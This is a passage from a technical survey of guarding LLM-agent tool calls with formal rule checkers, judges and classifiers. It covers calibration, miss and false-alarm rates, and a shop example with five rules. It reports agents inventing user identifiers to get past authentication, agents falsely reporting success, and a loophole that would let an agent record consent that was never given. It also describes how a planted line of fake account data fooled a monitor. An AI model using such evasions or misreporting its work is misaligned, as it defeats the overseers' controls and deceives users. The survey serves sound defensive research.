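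A gate can still enforce these rules, because it only has to update two counters as actions arrive. But no general method can determine in advance whether the rules will ever block anything.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which the check is possible. It can remember identities and compare them for equality. It can keep separate counters for each customer and a fixed number of shared ones, but counters may only go up. Each condition compares one counter, plus the amount in the current action if needed, with a fixed number. Two simplifications then make the analysis finite:

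- **Large totals are all alike.** With a limit of £200, a counter in whole pounds needs only 202 values: 0 to 200, and "over 200". A total that has passed the limit can never come back down.
- **One customer is enough.** Customers' counters do not affect one another, so if any sequence of actions takes somebody over the limit, a sequence involving only that customer does too.

With these simplifications, the check is in PSPACE, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. The language can express rules that require authentication before access, limit each customer's spending, and ban sending messages after the user has revoked permission. A daily limit needs no reset because each day gets a new counter, but a trusted clock has to supply the date.

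Small extensions can take a language outside this fragment. For example, a rule that nobody may receive more in refunds than they have paid compares two counters. Both counters only go up, but the difference between them can go down. Ray notes that such comparisons can make the problem undecidable again. A gate could enforce the refund rule as easily as it could enforce a fixed limit.

### The shop's five rules

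A JSON grammar expresses rule A. The other four fit first-order temporal logic, applied to a single conversation for rule B and to the shop's whole record for the rest:

- **Rule B:** □ ∀o: read(o) → ∃c: owner(o, c) ∧ ◆authenticated(c). When the assistant reads an order, the order must have an owner who has already authenticated.
- **Rule C:** □ ∀c, d, v: refund(c, d, v) → refunded(c, d) + v ≤ 200. A refund of v pounds to customer c on day d must not take that day's total over £200.
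- **Rule D:** □ ∀r, m: send(r, m) ∧ personal(m) → approved(r). If message m contains personal data, its recipient r must be on the approved list.
- **Rule E:** □ ∀p: pay(p) → ◇confirm(p). A confirmation must follow each payment p.

In the table, we assume that the records are correct and that every relevant action passes through the mechanism. Rejection here means checking a complete draft before any of its tool calls run.

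| Rule | Rejection with retry | Masking | Shield or gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Valid JSON | Exact | Exact, if the reply finishes | Exact, if it receives the whole reply |
| B. Authenticate first | Exact | Exact, with access to the records | Exact |
| C. Daily refund limit | Exact, with running totals | Exact, with a new grammar for each request | Exact, with running totals |
| D. No personal data to unapproved recipients | Through a judge | Through a judge of unfinished text | Through a judge |
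| E. Confirm every payment | Exact only if the draft contains both calls | Exact only if one text contains both calls | Not unless it can hold payments back |

### What the written rule leaves out

An exact check enforces only what somebody wrote down. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the consequences for agents that manage computer infrastructure, where data may change between an agent's decision and its action. They defined safety conditions for 16 operations and tested guards that check just before each change takes effect. Two of the three guards in this comparison err on the side of caution:

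| What the guard checks | Unsafe changes allowed | Harmless updates that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| The written safety conditions | 0% | 0% |
| Whether the record has changed at all | 0% | 80% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |

The guard with written conditions performed perfectly in this test, which covered only dangers that the conditions mentioned. Zheng and colleagues then added five dangers that the conditions left out, such as an approval that expires before the agent uses it. The guard with written conditions allowed the unsafe action in every one of these trials. The broader guards each stopped three of the five, because they reacted to any change in the data they watched.

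Adding the missing condition does not always solve the problem. In one of the five cases, an agent deletes a file just as another job starts to use it. The team added a check for such jobs, which worked if the job's entry was already in the database. If the database was still saving the entry when the deletion began, all 100 test deletions went wrong. The team fixed this by making both operations wait for the same lock, so neither could start while the other was in progress.

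The wording of a rule can also change its effect. Doshi and colleagues start from the requirement that the calendar agent "promptly notify" attendees of any change. Their formal version requires an email to every attendee directly after each update. If the agent has to move the same meeting twice to resolve a conflict, it can no longer wait and send one email with the final time.

In Kamath and colleagues' retail example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the rule does not check who owns the card, so it is safe only if the refund tool checks ownership.

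### Translating policies with language models

Writing formal rules by hand takes expertise, so developers increasingly ask language models to translate their policies. Dantas and colleagues collected results from earlier studies. On one benchmark, over 90% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, were grammatically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. For linear temporal logic (LTL), 44.4% of translations were correct without help and 86.1% when the user could resolve ambiguities interactively. Models have improved much since many of these studies, and planning problems differ from safety rules, so the figures are weak evidence of current error rates, but they show that a formal rule can be grammatical and still have the wrong meaning. Kamath and colleagues designed their own rule format and report that leading models can translate ordinary language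 into it.

The accuracy of a translation is hard to measure because a policy may have several correct formal versions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes that a strict comparison with a reference answer counts harmless differences in naming as errors. Even human annotators sometimes disagree about what type of rule a sentence expresses.

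The paper looks for mistakes by back-translation, which turns the formal rule back into ordinary language to compare it with the original. Its test includes 120 deliberate errors in which a permission is too broad, such as one covering a whole patient record when the policy mentions only one identifier in it. These errors are easy to overlook in use because the software still permits everything it should.

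Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the policy. Neither check proves that the translation is right.

### Generic rules on harmless runs

Developers could avoid translation by using ready-made rules. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five that require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings. They applied the rules to recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

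| Recorded runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The overall figure for harmless runs is 36 out of 123, or 29% (95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). Since the team did not rerun the agents, these figures don't show how many tasks would have failed with the rules in force.

The main cause of the false alarms is that the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with longer conversations, 52.5% of recorded runs include explicit permission before the agent changes anything, so the same rules could distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones.

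More specific rules did better. In banking, replacing the general rule about moving money with one that flags only transfers to payees absent from the account's earlier data reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%. The share of successful attacks flagged fell less, from 79% to 70%. The harmless-run figures come from only 25 runs, but in 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

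An attacker could defeat the first version of this rule by planting a line of text that looked like an entry in the account data. The planted line made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. The revised rule trusts a payee only if the name came from a lookup that the agent itself made. The planted line no longer worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

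## When the checker makes mistakes

Rule D, on personal data, has no exact check, so the shop needs a judge, which here means a classifier or language model that estimates whether a message breaks the rule. Most judges produce a score, and the software blocks any message whose score reaches a threshold.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose the judge rates each message as low, medium or high risk. The shop tries it on messages it has already sorted by hand, with these invented results:

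| Rating | Share of violations | Share of acceptable messages |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% |
| Medium | 25% | 18% |
| High | 70% | 2% |

The shop can then choose what to block:

| Blocked | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| High | 30% | 2% |
| High, and a random half of medium | 17.5% | 11% |
| High and medium | 5% | 20% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

Plotting the two error rates against each other gives the ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the shop to a different point on this curve, so the shop can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

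The best trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on how common violations are. Suppose one in 10,000 actions by a coding agent oversteps what the user authorised. Anthropic's auto mode classifier misses 17% of overstepping actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, in a million actions it would block 83 of the 100 overstepping ones and about 4,000 ordinary ones. Its fast first stage alone would catch ten more overstepping actions but block about 85,000 ordinary ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses when setting their thresholds, because real attacks are rare.

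### The best possible curve

For any given information, there is a best curve that no rule can improve on. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, identifies it through the likelihood ratio of each possible signal:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | violation) / P(signal | acceptable)

In the example, the ratio is 35 for a high rating, about 1.4 for medium and about 0.06 for low. It measures how many percentage points of violations the shop catches for each percentage point of false alarms. The best rule blocks the signals with the highest ratios first. If blocking every output with the next signal would cause too many false alarms, it blocks a random share of them. Any other rule blocks some outputs with lower ratios in place of ones with higher ratios, so it catches fewer violations for the same number of false alarms.

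Ray applies the lemma to gates. A developer might add a second prompt, a majority vote or a set of corrections to a judge. If these additions use only the same information as the judge, the combined system is another rule based on that information, so it cannot beat the best curve.

Combining judges can still help, because real judges fall short of the best curve. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a separate classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The pair stopped more attacks than either did alone, and did better than two separate classifiers, whose scores were more alike. The protected model computes its activations from the same conversation the separate classifier reads, so the combination comes closer to the best curve for that conversation but cannot pass it.

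The judge needs new information to improve the best curve itself. Ray showed judges two identically worded versions of each of 123 tool calls. The instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other, which made the call unauthorised. A judge that reads only the call can't tell the two apart better than chance. When also given the source, a judge with seven billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge with three billion parameters scored 56%, and one with half a billion scored 50%.

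Anthropic also gave its auto mode classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Useless information can mislead a real judge, even though an ideal rule could ignore it. Anthropic found that the classifier missed more overstepping actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on showing it the tool calls and the user's messages.

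### Errors over many steps

A miss rate that looks small for one action can be large for a whole task. Let m be the miss rate, and suppose an agent attempts H violations in one episode. If the judge's errors are independent, it catches all of them with probability (1 − m)^H, so the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^H

With m = 0.01 and H = 100, this is about 63%, the same as for 100 actions under a shield that accepts a 1% risk each time. To keep it at 5%, the shop would need a miss rate of about 0.05% per step.

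The first formula describes an agent that attempts a violation at every step, perhaps because an attacker controls it. Most agents do not do this. If each step is a violation with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qm)^H. With q = 0.01 and the same m and H, the risk falls to about 1%.

The 63% figure also depends on the judge's misses being independent. If the judge misses either all of an episode's violations or none, the episode's risk stays at 1%. If it never makes two misses in the same episode, the risk is Hm, which here is 100%.

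False alarms add up in the same way. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, an agent that makes 200 of them has a 55% chance of at least one needless block, assuming the errors are independent.

### Calibrating a threshold

Conformal calibration, which Einbinder and colleagues used to limit needless interventions, can also limit the miss rate. It works with any judge and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Ray's version has four steps:

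1. The developer collects n known violations that played no part in training the judge.
2. The judge scores each of them, and the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The developer chooses a target miss rate τ. The software computes k = (n + 1) × τ and rounds it down.
4. The threshold is the k-th lowest score. The software blocks everything that scores at least that much. If k is zero, it blocks everything.

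With 99 violations and a target of 5%, k is 5. If a new violation resembles the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The judge misses it only if the violation ranks in the lowest five, which happens 5% of the time. A poor judge gives some violations very low scores, so it meets the target only with a low threshold and many false alarms.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If a particular set contains unusually obvious violations, the threshold will be too high. With 99 violations and continuous scores, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and exceeds 8% for about 9% of them.

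Strict targets need a lot of data. For k to be at least 1, a 5% target requires 19 violations. To keep the risk at 5% for an episode with up to 100 violating steps, Ray divides the target by 100, which requires 1,999 violations. A developer can instead calibrate on whole episodes, using the lowest score among each episode's violations. A 5% target then requires only 19 episodes, but future episodes must resemble the recorded ones as a whole.

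All of this depends on future violations resembling the calibration set. As with the value filter, an attacker can break that assumption. Ray found that deliberate manipulation raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Replacing the agent's model can break it too, since the new model may make different mistakes or word them differently. The shop would then have to collect new violations, which takes time if they are rare. Updating the judge changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies.

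A change in prompt length alone can cause a checker to make mistakes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones with the same threshold. A simple linear probe missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of long ones. Another design's false-alarm rate rose from 1% on ordinary short prompts to 82% on long ones. The design the team selected for further work missed 9% of short attack prompts and 3% of long ones, so a better architecture solved most of the problem with length.

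The share of violations a checker misses also depends on the kind of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, on two sets of agent violations. It missed 15% of the violations in one set and 46% in the other, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% on both.

### Twenty-three judges on 132 instructions

Ray compared 23 judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker might plant, all from AgentDojo. Ray measured each judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better.

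For the calibration test, Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set each judge's threshold on one half, and measured its errors on the other. When the target was 5%, every judge met it only by blocking everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges, because each half contained only about 17 violations and the method needs 19.

With a 10% target, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half. A single innocent-looking violation can therefore lower it. At this setting, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests (95% interval 66% to 90%).

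The items were also short instructions, without the arguments of a tool call or the history that led to it. Some of the attacker's goals look harmless out of context. An instruction to pay a bill is fine from the user but not from a web page the agent has just read.

Judges did much better on 60 complete tool calls that Ray assembled. A seven-billion-parameter judge reached an AUC of 0.98 and, with a 10% target, had 6% misses and 3% false alarms. The set is small and hand-picked, so it probably overstates the judge's performance, but the contrast suggests that the poor results on AgentDojo come largely from missing context and too few examples.

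### Classifiers in use

The leading laboratories report much lower error rates for the classifiers they build for their own products. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent reviews any action that the coding agent Codex proposes to take outside its sandbox. The table compares it with the systems from Anthropic and Google.

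| System | False alarms | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related conversations | At most 0.05% of traffic | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attack attempts | 3.5% of the previous generation's compute |
| Google's selected probe for cyberattack requests | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions | 8.6% of short attack prompts | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model judge |
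| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same requests | 0.3% and 14.1% | 8.6% | A language-model call for every prompt |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of tool calls | 17% of real overstepping actions, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | A fast check, with a slower one only for flagged actions |
| Codex Auto-review | At most 0.9% of reviewed actions | 9.7% of synthetic overstepping actions, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | A review of about 7% of actions |

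These rows are not a ranking, because every laboratory used its own tests and the systems detect different things. Google's probe checks users' requests, not the model's output. The first row doesn't include a miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if one attack strategy got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Their earlier test of the probe alone, on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, comes closer to a miss rate. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

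Checking in stages keeps the costs low. In Anthropic's system for weapons-related conversations, the probe monitors everything at almost no extra cost and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues did the same for Google, using a probe that passed only the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

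The two reviewers of agent actions have higher miss rates, perhaps because they must judge what the user authorised as well as what the action does. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which does not clearly permit overwriting the project's shared history. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security, and they do not expect that systems of this kind will.

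### Judging unfinished text

The same judge receives different information in each of the three positions. Suppose the shop uses it to enforce rule D:

- **Inside decoding**, it has to score unfinished text. "Her address is" may continue with "not something I can share" or with the address.
- **Before an action**, it can read the whole proposed call, including the recipient and the full text of an email. It cannot read the result, such as what a script will print when it runs.
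- **After the output**, it can read the whole draft before the server releases it.

Suppose 30% of the model's continuations of "Her address is" would disclose the address. Even a perfect judge can only assign that fragment a 30% risk. If the software stops every reply there, it also stops the 70% that would have been harmless. If it lets them continue, it has to catch the disclosures later. The value filter that Einbinder and colleagues built needs an estimate of this kind for every candidate token. A fragment never contains more information than the complete text, so the best curve for fragments cannot be better than the best curve for complete texts.

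Yu and colleagues measured the difference by running the same judges on complete replies and after every sentence. The table shows F1 scores on their own benchmark. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations that are flagged, and a perfect score is 100.

| Judge | F1 on complete replies | Safe replies flagged after some sentence | Unsafe replies flagged by the second sentence | By the sixth |
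|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.3 | 45% | 52% | 95% |
| WildGuard 7B | 95.4 | 45% | 62% | 93% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.8 | 59% | 75% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 7% | 31% | 89% |

Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 95.3 on complete replies. It could not have done so while wrongly flagging 45% of safe ones, unless unsafe replies far outnumbered safe ones in the test. Judging sentence by sentence therefore probably caused most of its false alarms. Some of the increase comes from checking each reply repeatedly, and some from judging it before the rest of the text is available. GPT-5.5 avoided most false alarms but flagged fewer than a third of unsafe replies by the second sentence. The false alarm rate also depends on the test material. On WildGuardTest, the same version of Qwen3Guard flagged only 8% of safe replies.

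Waiting for more text makes a checker's judgement more reliable but delays it. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compared detectors at fixed false-alarm rates. At a 5% rate, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught 85% of unsafe replies, a median of 7 tokens after the harm began. At 1%, the median delay rose to 17 tokens. The paper's own detector was faster, with delays of 5 tokens at the 5% rate and about 8 at 1%, though it needed only one suspicious token to flag a reply, while Qwen3Guard needed two in a row.

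A judge for unfinished text is hard to train if the training data label only whole conversations, because a harmless opening gets the label "harmful" whenever the conversation later turns bad. If half of the conversations with that opening turn bad, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5. When training their probe, Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the points where its harm score is highest, so it can score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

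A judge can also learn to ignore the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested an early version of their streaming classifier on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, whereas random guessing would get 25%. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so it could do well by judging only the prompt. The team added 106,043 replies designed to correct this, including many that turn harmful partway through, and averaged the retrained model with the original. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%.

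The finished classifier matches the best open judges of complete replies on those benchmarks, and it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on one high-end chip handling 64 replies at once. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports a similar result for classifying prompts, with its streaming method beating the best conventional classifier by 2.2 points on average. A streaming classifier can therefore be as accurate as an existing judge of complete text, because neither reaches the best possible curve. But Lenin and colleagues' benchmark score counts a flag at any point in the reply, so it does not measure how much harmful text the user would have read before the flag.

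The software also needs a threshold for how many suspicious tokens justify stopping a reply. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single spike doesn't cause a false alarm. Lenin and colleagues stop the reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. They rejected rules that require a long run of high scores, because these cannot catch a very short harmful answer. The same limitation matters for rule D, since a phone number may take up only a few tokens.

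If the assistant sends its messages through an email tool, the shop can avoid judging fragments. The whole message is an argument of the tool call, so the judge can read all of it before any of it is sent.

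## Gates on the tool calls of language-model agents

A tool call is both text and a proposed action, so software can constrain it while the model writes it, discard it and sample another, or block it before it runs. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, combines all three mechanisms.

### How Agent-C enforces rule B

In one of the benchmark's cases, a customer called Aarav Anderson gives an order number and asks to exchange two tea kettles. The agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3-8B, first tried to look up the order without authenticating the customer. With an open-weight model, Agent-C handles each tool call as follows:

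1. The model writes the name of a tool, here `get_order_details`.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, the software deletes its tokens and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call is complete, the software looks up the facts that the rules depend on, such as who owns the order. The tools' developers supply read-only functions for these lookups.
4. The software adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver called Z3 then determines whether any continuation of this longer trace could satisfy the rules.
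5. If one could, the application runs the call. In this case none could, because authenticating later does not repair a lookup that came first. The software deletes the whole call and the model writes another, with penalties that make the same violation less likely.
6. If every attempt fails, the software issues a call to `emit_error`. This tool changes nothing, but it puts the likely reasons for the failure into the model's context. The developer sets the number of attempts.

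After the rejection, the agent identified the customer by name and postcode, read the order and completed the exchange.

Agent-C's grammar mask constrains decoding to guarantee only the format of the call. The solver checks rule B once the call is complete, so Agent-C enforces that rule by rejecting calls that break it and retrying.

With a closed model, Agent-C cannot delete part of a call and continue from there. It sends the full prompt again for every attempt. Kamath and colleagues measured the difference by running Qwen3-8B both ways. Token counts are averages for each time the agent runs the model:

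| Tasks and method | Completed within the rules | Input tokens | Output tokens | Discarded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, deleting part of the text | 42% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail, resampling whole calls | 37% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline, deleting part of the text | 39% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline, resampling whole calls | 37% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

Neither method let a violation through. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 set to always pick the most probable token, so the model's corrections probably come mostly from the error message and not from resampling.

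### Conformance and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and on 34 tasks of their own in which the customer asks for something forbidden. They compared it with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, and with AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the action to take if they hold. In this comparison, every rule's action was to reject the tool call.

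The table shows conformance, which is the share of tasks in which the agent followed every rule:

| Guard | Three open Qwen3 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 81% |
| DynaGuard | 74% | Not tested |
| AgentSpec | 82% | Not tested |
| Agent-C | 100% | 100% |

AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools, which matters for rule B. In one test, a customer authenticated honestly and then asked to return a laptop from somebody else's order. With AgentSpec, the agent tried to fetch that order. Agent-C rejected the call because the order did not belong to the authenticated customer, and the agent eventually passed the case to a human.

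Most of the agents also completed more ordinary tasks with Agent-C:

| Model and tasks | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 26% | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17% | 17% | 39% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 77% | – | – | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42% | – | – | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71% | – | – | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38% | – | – | 43% |

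These figures count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rules. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 38% of retail tasks, so it could not have scored higher than that. Part of the improvement therefore comes from how completion is defined. But Agent-C's 53% is well above that limit, so many runs must have completed the task after a call was blocked. The guard also made Qwen3-32B take 44% longer per ordinary task.

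The 100% figure measures compliance with the written rules, which leave a lot unverified. In the benchmark, a customer authenticates by giving an email address, or a name and postcode, so anybody who knows these details passes. Some actions also require the customer's explicit consent. To make this checkable, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. The solver verifies that the agent made this call but not that the customer agreed, so an agent could record consent nobody had given and still score 100%.

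### Simple gates that raised task success

Agent-C's gains do not require a solver. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short checks for the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Each check reads the database before a proposed change and either allows the change or refuses it and gives a reason. One blocks cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, one checks baggage charges, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one blocks changes to any record the agent has not read.

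The checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to how the tools behave. The airline's cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, regardless of policy. When the agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, it gets no error message and may report success, but the database is now wrong and the benchmark scores the run as a failure. Of the failures they observed, 78% were silent in this way. Blocking the call leaves the database intact, so the agent can still finish correctly. If the agent should refuse the customer's request, blocking the cancellation may be enough for the run to succeed.

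Two further results support this explanation. Success rose from 14% to 33% on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, while the smaller rise on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. The checks also added little in a retail setting where the tools themselves reject forbidden changes.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time, so developers should measure each check separately. The suite also lets a call through if a check crashes, which avoids needless blocks but can allow a forbidden change. The software records the error.

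GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment with five runs per task. The confidence interval for the improvement only just excludes zero.

Other agents have recovered from blocks much less often. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. The gate intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks, but recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks. In many of the violations that got through, the models invented user identifiers to get past authentication.

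A rule like Agent-C's should catch an invented identifier, because it compares the result of an actual lookup with the order's owner. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, which also used different models and returned errors differently. Dantas and colleagues point out that Sah's finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

### How a block changes what the agent does next

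A gate also affects the actions the agent proposes afterwards. Ray measured this by running an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B through 949 AgentDojo episodes in each of three conditions. The agent read material that contained an attacker's instructions. A language-model judge scored every proposed tool call, and the gate dropped any call whose score reached a threshold.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
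|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, strict threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. More than half of the episodes were office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, in which no attack succeeded even without a gate. On these tasks, the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%, with no security benefit. The lenient gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

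Ray then reran 389 episodes from the other three groups of tasks and compared the outcomes pair by pair. The attack succeeded only without the strict gate in 34 episodes and only with it in 5. Ray attributes those 5 to a block that led the agent to take different steps, after which the attack succeeded.

Some of those five cases may be due to chance, because the agent can behave differently from run to run. In the main experiment's travel tasks, nine attacks succeeded with the lenient gate and eight without it, even though the gate blocked nothing. The five cases are therefore weak evidence of how often gates cause attacks to succeed, though the strict gate clearly prevented far more successful attacks than it could have caused.

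A judge's test scores did not predict how well it would work as a gate. In Ray's earlier test on fixed instructions, none of the other 22 judges did significantly better than Gemma 2 9B. As a gate on the banking tasks, the same model blocked up to 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, and the share of completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%.

### Why logs from ungated runs are not enough

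Developers want to estimate a gate's effect from existing logs by counting the recorded actions it would have blocked. Ray uses an example of two agents to prove that this cannot work in general. The version below applies the example to the shop, with invented numbers.

Each agent makes two proposals. The first breaks a rule 10% of the time. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart. Without a gate, the two agents produce identical logs.

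When the gate blocks a tool call, agent A proposes something harmless instead. Agent B proposes another way to do the same thing, and this second proposal breaks a rule half the time.

If the shop wants no violations at all, the gate has to block the first proposal from either agent, even though that proposal is harmless 90% of the time. With agent A, the gate can allow the second proposal, so it blocks an average of 0.9 harmless proposals per episode. With agent B, it must also block the second proposal, which raises the average to 1.4. The shop can't tell from its logs which agent it has, because neither agent was ever refused anything.

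The shop therefore has to run the agent with the gate on and compare the results with ungated runs of the same tasks. A threshold calibrated on old violations has the same problem, because what an agent tries after a refusal may be unlike anything in the calibration set.

A gate can also use its own earlier decisions. In another of Ray's examples, the first proposal looks either suspicious or innocent, and an agent that is blocked tries once more with a proposal that always looks innocent. This second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious and 2% if it looked innocent. With the risk limited to 5% per episode, the best gate that keeps a record of the first proposal blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step. For the shop, a harmless-looking payment request therefore deserves more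 suspicion if it follows a blocked one.

### Harm spread over several calls

An agent can do damage through a series of calls that each look acceptable. Dantas and colleagues describe such effects as "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". Rule C deals with one simple case by keeping a running total of each customer's refunds. But if an attacker spreads refunds over fifty customers, no single total reaches £200, so the shop would also need a limit on all refunds together.

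Agent-C can forbid combinations of calls as well as single ones. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from reading a customer's records and then emailing an outside address. Somebody has to think of each combination in advance. Agent-C also starts each run with an empty trace, so a rule that covers several conversations has to use the shop's stored records.

Harm spread across several tool calls is harder to detect when the rule depends on meaning. An assistant could break rule D by sending a customer's street in one message and the house number in the next. A judge that reads one message at a time may pass both. To catch the disclosure, it has to read each new message together with the earlier ones to the same recipient.

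### Facts that change after the check

If two copies of the shop's assistant each handle a £120 refund for the same customer at the same moment, both gates read a total of £0 for the day and approve, so the customer receives £240. Each check was correct when it ran. Kamath and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no other process changes the tools' data, but a shop with many customers and several agents cannot assume that.

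Zheng and colleagues measured the problem on a real database by having another process change the data between the check and the agent's write. Unsafe changes still occurred in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check.

The remedy is to have the database check the condition and write the change as a single, indivisible operation. For rule C, the instruction would be "add £120 to today's total if the total is now at most £80". One of the two refunds then fails. The guard with written conditions in the same study works this way and takes only about 0.2 milliseconds per write. If an outside bank makes the payment, the shop can reserve the amount in its own database before sending the payment.

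A common alternative is to give each record a version number and refuse a write if the number has changed since the agent read the record. The software has to supply the number the agent read, because models sometimes copy it wrongly. If the agent reads version 17 but puts 18 in its request, and another process has meanwhile updated the record to version 18, the numbers match and the outdated action goes through. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave a wrong version number in 44% of its proposals, and 15% of all decisions with this model ended in an unsafe change. No decisions ended in an unsafe change when the software supplied the number it had recorded when the agent read the record.

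### Half-finished tasks and repeated denials

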